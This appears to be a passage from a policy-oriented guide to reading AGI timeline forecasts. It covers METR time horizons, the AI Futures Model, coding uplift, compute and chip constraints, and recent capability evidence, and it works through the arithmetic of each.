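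An AI takeover is a different event from the arrival of AGI. AGI could arrive and remain under human control, so a forecast of takeover also depends on how well people manage the technology. If a takeover would require AGI, the two are related by

chance of takeover = chance of AGI × chance of takeover if AGI arrives

Someone who puts the probability of takeover at 20% and thinks AGI would lead to it 40% of the time must put the probability of AGI at 50%. Christiano's "high risk" could mean 10% or 60%, so we can't calculate a forecast of AGI from it. We can infer only that Christiano thinks very capable AI within three years is at least as likely as the takeover.

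### What it means when forecasters change their minds

In 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release, most people who publish repeated AGI forecasts moved their dates earlier. During 2025 they mostly moved them later, and in 2026 they have moved them earlier again.

Whether forecasters move their timelines earlier or later depends on what they expected as well as on what happened. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that by August, the length of software task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about every 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up, but less than he had thought it might, so he moved away from the shortest timelines. When experts pushed back their AGI forecasts in 2025, it therefore did not mean that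 AI progress had slowed down.

By July 2026, Wiblin had shortened his timeline by about a year, partly because useful AI agents had arrived earlier than expected and AI companies' revenue was growing faster. He still thought there was a very real chance that the transition would take until the mid-2030s.

Changing a forecast in response to evidence is a good sign. A forecaster who gives the same date for five years has either been lucky or ignored new evidence. But revisions in a predictable direction are a warning sign. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance and thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to raise this to 60% or lower it to 20%. Their forecast is consistent because the average of the two is 40%. If they expected it to go up on average, they should raise it today. Metaculus users cut decades from their median forecast between 2020 and early 2025, which suggests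 that they reacted too slowly, although the reversal in 2025 shows that nobody could have safely assumed the trend would continue.

The size of a forecaster's surprise is also informative. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published updated forecasts. Less than three months later, measurements from METR led the group to estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November. Such unlikely events do sometimes happen, but this one is a reason to suspect that the August range was too narrow and to treat the group's new, much earlier dates as tentative.

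Forecasters read each other's work and look at the same METR graph, so if ten of them revise their forecasts in the same month, those revisions are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

### Two forecasts that are easy to misuse

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions each autumn and grades them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine, the last of which reads in full "AGI 2027," with no definition or probability. The other eight describe events, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents.

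The prediction doesn't define AGI, so next autumn readers will be able to disagree about whether it came true, with no way to settle the question. Lee defends it on the grounds that it may be more a flourish for the report's tenth year than a measurement, and that the choice of definition largely decides the date. But if the definition matters that much, readers need to know which one Benaich had in mind. A year earlier, the report predicted that a major retailer would get over 5% of its online sales through AI agents. That prediction failed, and readers could learn from the failure because the prediction had a threshold. The report grades its own forecasts, but that isn't a good reason for an adviser to cite "AGI 2027", because this forecast can't be clearly graded.

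The second example is a news story from 12 October 2026, Voss (2026), *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. It is about Kokotajlo, and it has at least three problems:

- The figure dates from January. In April, Kokotajlo had brought his median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The group's timelines became slightly shorter again in August, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.
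- The story makes the familiar mistake of giving 2027, his single most likely year, as his earlier median.
- The headline attaches 2034 to AGI, while the article later attaches it to superintelligence. Kokotajlo's January median for AGI was December 2030.

The story appeared months after the AI Futures Project had corrected similar mistakes in the Guardian and the Independent. An official who relied on the October headline would have thought a prominent forecaster was becoming more relaxed, when he had become more worried over the year.

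### A checklist for quoting a forecast

1. Find the forecaster's own words, and check for a later update.
2. Give the date when they made the forecast, which may be months before the article that quotes it.
3. Name the milestone and say what it requires.
4. Say whether the date is a median, a most likely year or an average. If the forecaster gave no probability, say so.
5. Give the range as well as the middle, or the chance by the year that matters for the decision.
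6. State any conditions, such as no government action to slow AI down.
7. Convert "within three years" into calendar dates before comparing it with an older statement.
8. Mention what the forecaster stands to gain and what they can see that others can't.
9. Ask what observation would show that the forecast was wrong. If there isn't one, leave the forecast out.

A briefing could describe the Metaculus forecast this way: "In mid to late 2026, Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that by November 2030 a single AI system would pass a four-part test, which includes assembling a model car. They gave a 25% chance that one would pass by March 2028, and a 25% chance that one would pass only after October 2036 or never."

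## Extrapolating trends and using timeline models

Company leaders and Metaculus users rarely show how they arrived at a date, but people who extrapolate trends do. They choose something measurable, work out how fast it has been growing, and calculate when it will reach a level they think corresponds to a milestone. A timeline model is a more elaborate version of this. An adviser can check every input, and often one or two guesses determine most of the answer.

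### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant for real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

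1. Assemble the tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. Time people on them. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than an ordinary average. Where reliable timings are missing, it relies on estimates.
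3. Run the AI on each task six times, and check the runs for cheating.
4. Fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time.

The curve is a logistic one, and it can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^b)

where T is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of T that makes the chance 0.8. If H is eight hours and b is 1, the 80% horizon is two hours. A flatter curve, with b at 0.7, would put it at just over one hour. Two reports about the same AI can therefore differ several-fold because they quote different success rates.

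A 50% horizon doesn't mean the AI has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest values

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has since grown faster, although the exact rate depends on which tasks are used. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random noise.

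| Model | When METR published the measurement | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one working week |

The last row comes from a new version of the measurement, which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published it on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the working-week figure and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. That fits the table, where going from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours took about four doublings in fifteen months.

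A working year is about 2,000 hours, or fifty times a working week, so getting from one to the other takes 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach a working year after about 20 months, in the middle of 2028. At the older rate of seven months, it would take until early 2030. Both dates assume that growth stays exponential. METR prefers an exponential because it fits the past much better than a straight line and because the data show no slowdown. But a good fit so far can't rule out a later slowdown, because a trend that will level off can look exponential in its early years.

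### What a time horizon does not measure

A horizon of one week refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A one-week horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can replace an employee for a week, because METR's human testers come to each task without any background, much like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project might need far less time.

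The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and have results that no program can score. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

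Time horizons vary widely even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades and a 90% horizon of hours or days on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

Long horizons are hard to measure because few test tasks are that long. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its test suite at the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The longer tasks added in November should help, though Kinniment and colleagues still say capabilities are getting harder to measure.

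Errors of this kind affect forecast dates less than they seem to. METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone can make a measured horizon too long or too short by a factor of two. That is one doubling, which moves an extrapolated date by only about four months. Uncertainty about which horizon is needed matters much more. The difference between needing a one-month horizon and a ten-year one is nearly seven doublings, or about two years at the latest rate and four at the older one.

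Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Getting from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than getting from thirty minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Progress would look faster than it was while AI systems were crossing this easier range. Current systems are well past it, so a trend fitted only to recent models should be less distorted.

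### An earlier approach: biological anchors

Before METR measured its trend, the most influential timeline model was based on computing power. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published it as a draft in 2020. The model assumed that comparisons with biology could be used to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI. The lowest estimate was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the highest was all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution. The two are about seventeen orders of magnitude apart. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

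Cotra then projected when someone could afford that much computation, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms. The median estimate was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because deep learning had kept improving, sometimes surprisingly fast, and partly because a lower level of capability, enough to automate AI research, now seemed sufficient to set off a transformation.

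Sarma and colleagues think computing trends have real predictive value because they follow from hardware economics and investment. But with a range of seventeen orders of magnitude, the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement, and the model did not directly measure what AI systems could do. Later modellers kept the projection of computing power and looked for a better way to estimate how much AGI would require.

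### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released the model it now uses, the *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. Its dates for the full automation of coding were three to five years later than those from the group's previous model, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The model projects effective compute, which combines raw computing power and better algorithms in one number. If a company doubles its computing power and finds algorithms that need half as much, its effective compute goes up fourfold. To forecast when the automated coder (AC) will arrive, the authors have to decide what level of effective compute produces one. Until the summer of 2026 they used time horizons for this. In August the AI Futures Project added company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

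| Method | Trend the authors extend | What they have to guess | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's horizon | The horizon that an AC would have | Possibly no finite horizon is enough, and small changes in the shape of the trend move the date by decades |
| Coding uplift | Uplift minus one | The uplift that an AC would provide | Nobody has measured today's uplift well |
| Revenue | Annual revenue of the leading AI developer | Revenue at the time an AC arrives | Revenue also depends on prices, margins and how much computing power goes to customers |

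The weakness of extrapolating time horizons is that the result depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. Ten doublings take a horizon from two hours to about a working year. If each doubling takes four months, the total is 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 26 months. If each takes 10% longer, it is 64. The model has a parameter for this change in doubling time, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that adjusting it could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The required horizon is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that in April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

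The revenue method relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. That implies roughly tenfold growth a year, but the method uses five- to sevenfold to allow for an expected slowdown. Revenue would grow a hundredfold in two years at the tenfold rate, and in about two years and seven months at a sixfold rate.

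The overall forecast is a weighted mixture of the three methods. Each author chooses their own weights, and uplift gets the most weight. They favor it because they think the uplift an automated coder would provide is easier to estimate than its time horizon or the matching revenue, and that the uplift trend is closer to a steady exponential than the time-horizon trend.

The authors then adjust what comes out:

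- Kokotajlo accepts the model's dates almost unchanged. He moves them one month earlier, because events have been moving at roughly 75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.
- Eli Lifland moves them later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He did the same with the previous model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly harder coding milestone. His own median was 2030, and he now thinks it looks more accurate.
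- Brendan Halstead considers the model overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

In April, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2030, down from early 2032 but still two years later than Kokotajlo's. Part of the gap comes from the inputs each man chose for the model, which has 33 parameters, and part comes from considerations outside it. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland guessed that the biggest of these was "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, and Lifland feels that it will take longer.

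All of these dates assume, as mentioned earlier, that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any slowdown caused by policy. Before August the group was unclear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that the authors allowed for non-technical delays, but some of them explicitly assumed none. An official can use the dates as a baseline for judging what a negotiated pause or a cap on training runs would change.

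### Working through the uplift model

The authors also published a simple version of the uplift method with only three inputs, and anyone with a calculator can check it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows exponentially is the part above 1:

uplift(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is the uplift today, t is the time in months, and d is the number of months that the part above 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, so the wait is

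log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that is May 2028. Other inputs give quite different dates.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | February 2030 |
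| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 1.04 | 10 months | 20 | 89 months | January 2034 |

The threshold matters least, even though it sounds like the wildest guess. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, while doubling the doubling time doubles the time needed to reach the threshold. The starting value matters most when it is close to 1, because the tiny part above 1 then needs several more doublings. Going from 1.04 to 2 takes 23 months, longer than going from 2 to 20.

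### How well anyone has measured coding uplift

Only one piece of evidence behind Kokotajlo's three inputs is an experiment.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift today | 2 | An Anthropic staff survey (4), a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt for AI research labour as a whole (1.7), and a METR study of developers (1.04 to 1.2) |
| Doubling time | 5 months | Anthropic staff surveys, lengthened out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth |
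| Uplift at AC | 20 | The full model's figure of 32, lowered by judgement |

Staff surveys are weak evidence of how much time AI saves, because people are bad at judging this. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR's later study, with newer tools, found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks those figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

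The doubling time depends even more heavily on surveys. Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model released in September 2025 and 4 with one the company was using about seven months later. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second model was unusually good for its date. They argue that exaggeration by staff affects the doubling time only if it has been getting worse.

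That argument is too generous. The earlier figure is a median among 30 of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, so they aren't directly comparable. The earlier figure is also so close to 1 that small errors in it greatly change the estimated growth rate. If the true values were 1.5 and 2, the part above 1 would have doubled once in seven months, and at that rate going from an uplift of 2 to 20 would take about 30 months.

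Other researchers have tried to infer uplift from how much code engineers produce. Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to estimate how much human effort each day's contributions to one code repository would have required. It found signs of uplift but concluded that they are not causal evidence, because nobody knows how long the same engineers would have taken without AI.

In July METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would mean for its researchers. If a share β of their time goes on coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

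researcher uplift = (rise in code output)^β

If they spend half their time coding, the result is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If they spend 30% of it coding, the result is about 1.9. Both figures are too high if much of the extra code is worth less than the code people used to write.

The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,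 and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

This measures overall progress, so it can't simply replace the uplift of 2 in the formula. But it makes the bottom rows of the earlier table hard to believe for a leading AI company, because AI that made engineers only 4% faster could hardly account for most of a doubling in the pace of research. It doesn't help check the doubling time, which is now the input most worth measuring.

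Readers of the AI Futures Project blog raised a more basic objection to using uplift when they asked why a large speed-up should mean that a company could do without its programmers. If engineers must still do 5% of the original work and AI does the other 95% instantly, the uplift is 1 / 0.05 = 20, which is Kokotajlo's threshold, but nothing gets finished without the engineers. The full model avoids this result by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That assumption is plausible, but a rising uplift doesn't prove it. A more direct test would be whether companies ship good software without anyone who can code.

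### Whether agreement between the methods adds confidence

The three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. The AI Futures Project sees this agreement as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts are robust, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. He stresses that he did not work out the results in advance: "I just made guesses about the parameters."

Agreement among the methods is stronger evidence if they could easily have been wrong in different directions. Suppose each method has a typical error of 18 months. If the errors are independent, averaging three estimates reduces the typical error to about 10 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the average is still about 17 months, so the second and third methods barely improve the estimate.

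The three methods' errors are probably closely related. The same people chose the inputs for all three, and each method feeds into the same projection of effective compute, so all three dates will be too early if chip supply or investment falls short. All three also rely partly on Anthropic. Its staff supplied the uplift surveys, its revenue informs the revenue trend, and its Opus 4.6 was one of the models that prompted the shorter time-horizon forecast. An exceptional year at Anthropic would therefore affect all three methods.

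Guessing inputs without calculating the result doesn't protect against bias either. Someone who already expects an automated coder in 2028 will tend to find the inputs that produce that date reasonable. The authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased, and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

The agreement is still some evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on a quirk of METR's tasks, since the revenue trend could have pointed to 2040 instead. But all three methods assume that recent trends will continue, so their agreement provides little evidence about that assumption.

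Forecasts from people outside the group would be better evidence. The METR researcher who criticised the time-horizon parameter built a model with eight parameters instead of 33, and it predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development around 2032. That is a harder milestone than automated coding, so the later date doesn't contradict the AI Futures Project's forecast. But the researcher designed the model as a simplified version of the 33-parameter one, so it is only partly independent. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies test the assumptions of influential models and compare predictions with outcomes. A government could fund this at modest cost.

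### From an automated coder to AGI

An automated coder could replace a company's programmers and still be unable to run a negotiation or manage a hospital ward. Forecasters care about automated coding because they expect it to speed up AI research, and they expect faster research to produce AI that can do the remaining kinds of work.

AI will probably speed up research much less than it speeds up coding. Under METR's formula, a coding uplift of 20 makes researchers who spend half their time coding only about 4.5 times as productive, unless AI also helps with the other half of their work. That half includes deciding which experiments are worth running, which AI researchers call research taste. In an early result from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

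In METR's November tests, models did worse on work that needs more judgement. They had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible for much professional work.

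More research labour also has to produce faster progress, but experiments need scarce computing power, which could limit the gains. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speed-up without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but that a shortage could still slow progress later. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

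In a small 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters doubted that AI progress would accelerate greatly. Eight experts gave a median 20% chance that it would triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to assume AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts barely changed theirs. These figures are only suggestive because the pilot had so few participants, and they predate the evidence from 2026.

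The wait between the two milestones is therefore also uncertain. In January, Kokotajlo's median dates for an automated coder and for AI as good as top experts at nearly everything were about a year apart. Halstead's simulations allow for much more variety. Some have no maximum wait, others cap it at ten, five or two years, and a quarter have a minimum of six months.

An adviser can combine the two steps roughly. Take Halstead's 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and suppose that AGI follows within two years half the time. The chance of AGI by January 2032 is then at least

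0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

The probability is somewhat higher if a coder that arrives in 2030 or 2031 might lead to AGI quickly, and lower if governments or companies might slow development. The 50% is only an example, and the published trends in coding are little help in choosing a better number.

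## Testing the claim that AGI could arrive by 2030

Trends in coding can't show how soon AI will do the rest of cognitive work. Benjamin Todd makes the wider case in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (published March 2025, updated October 2026). He asks what has made AI better, how long that can continue, and what happens when it can't. Todd defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, a stricter definition than the one used here.

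### The argument in six steps

1. Four methods have driven recent progress: larger base models, reinforcement learning for reasoning, more thinking time, and agent scaffolding.
2. All four depend on more computing power and more research, and growing investment pays for both.
3. Nothing is likely to stop that growth before about 2028.
4. If it continues, AI will be able to do most cognitive work, or at least most AI research, by about 2030.
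5. Between about 2028 and 2032, shortages of chips, electricity and researchers will slow the growth.
6. So either AI becomes good enough by about 2030 to sustain its own progress, or progress slows markedly.

A base model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, and it improves with more computing power and data. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model problems with checkable answers and adjust it to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. More thinking time means using more computing power on each question after training. Agent scaffolding is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which it plans, acts and revises its plan.

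Small gains in reliability can suddenly make agents useful. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

There is good evidence that these methods work, at least for the skills companies train. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which showed no change, came from a test that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that set-up.

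The argument depends mostly on step 4, because growth in inputs doesn't guarantee any particular ability. Todd supports this step by extending trends, including the time horizons and coding uplift discussed above, as well as a trend in revenue. Leading AI companies earn about $100 billion a year, and their revenue has more than tripled annually. If it kept tripling, it would approach $10 trillion around 2030, and Todd thinks earning that much would require a system close to AGI. He calls the $10 trillion threshold an order-of-magnitude guess. A threshold of $1 trillion would bring the date forward by about two years, and AI could earn that much by doing a few valuable kinds of work very well.

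The either-or in step 6 doesn't strictly follow. Progress could slow gradually and still reach AGI in the mid-2030s. AI that falls short of AGI could also earn enough to pay for more chip factories and power stations, which would postpone the slowdown. The argument is still a reason to think that the chance of AGI in any single year is higher before 2030 than long afterwards.

Todd's own rough odds imply a smaller drop in the yearly chance than the either-or suggests. He gives 40% to AI with transformative effects arriving in the next few years, 30% to its arriving later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If "the next few years" means before 2030, the 40% is about 15% a year. The 30% for later arrival is half of the remaining 60%, which over six years is about 11% a year. Todd says these odds can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

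### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Negele and colleagues reviewed work up to November 2025 for RAND Europe and found no shortage that would clearly stop progress before AGI. Newer figures mostly support this finding for the next two years, although the supply of computing power is growing more slowly than it was.

Negele and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Todd puts the growth at over fourfold. Chip supply is now growing more slowly than that. According to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Companies can still make their largest training runs grow faster than this by using a bigger share of their chips or training for longer,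 but only for a while.

Chip factories are likely to become a tighter limit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, already devotes about half of its most advanced capacity to AI. Once AI uses all of that capacity, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories, which need lithography machines that only one company, ASML, makes. 80,000 Hours estimates that these constraints could hold growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.56 a year (1.2 × 1.3).

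Better algorithms also increase effective compute. Todd estimates that they triple it each year, so effective compute has recently grown 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year, or 144-fold in two years. The table shows how long the same increase would take if growth slowed.

| Situation | Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly gain from algorithms | Time for a 144-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4× | 3× | 2 years |
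| Training grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | 3× | 2.5 years |
| Chip factories limit growth | 1.5× | 3× | 3.3 years |
| Algorithmic research slows as well | 1.5× | 1.5× (an assumed figure) | 6.1 years |

If AGI were already close, a chip shortage alone would delay it by a few years at most. A long delay would require algorithmic progress to slow too, which the shortage could cause because researchers need computing power for their experiments.

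The threefold gain from algorithms is one of the less certain inputs. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. This is probably a low estimate, because their models were tiny by commercial standards and the leading companies keep their best methods secret. The results also suggest that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from choosing and cleaning data.

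Electricity is a serious constraint, but so far companies have found ways around it. Negele and colleagues cite a projection that AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total generating capacity. Companies have brought in mobile gas generators and arranged to reopen a nuclear plant. Todd expects AI chips to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40% or more. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price, but power stations would still take years to build.

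Data looked like the tightest limit in 2024, when companies were already training on most of the good text on the internet. Reinforcement learning has eased the problem. A model can attempt 100,000 maths problems, and its developers can train the next model on the correct solutions. This method is much harder to use where nobody can easily check the answers. Some of the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning have also already been made. It used a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, so from here its compute can grow only as fast as total training compute.

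AI companies should be able to keep increasing their spending and staff until about 2030. A training run on the scale Todd expects around 2028 would cost roughly $10 billion, which the leading companies can afford, but another hundredfold increase would require trillions of dollars. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000, and there may not be enough capable researchers for the whole industry to grow like that.

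These figures support steps 2 and 3 of the argument reasonably well. The slowdown in step 5 is also likely, unless AI revenue grows enough that companies can pay to remove the shortages.

### What OpenAI's pretraining loss adds

In November 2026, OpenAI released data on its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The data bear on whether larger base models are still bringing gains. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, and OpenAI reports it as the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of five means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among five equally likely options.

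Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

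The data don't show why this happened. AI might be speeding up the research, which would support Todd's argument. A more ordinary explanation comes from gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent rate won't last. Spreading the whole fall evenly from 2022 to late 2026 gives roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the old rate and a little over a quarter of the new one.

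The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have made the old trend look too flat, but it can't explain a break in 2026. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

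Even a correct measurement of loss wouldn't be a direct measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls, but stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which can have a large effect on ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models improved enormously.

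The analysis is therefore good evidence that one of the four drivers is working again, but weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that current base models are already good enough to become a superhuman AI researcher with further training, so better ones may not be necessary.

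### The strongest evidence of ability

The most striking results are in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in September 2026 concerned the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's system produced over 100 billion pieces of text while working on it, which 80,000 Hours equates to about a thousand years of human thinking. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

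These proofs counter the older objection that AI only recombines what is in its training data and can't produce important new ideas. But few jobs are like mathematics, where a problem has an exact statement and a computer can check a formal proof.

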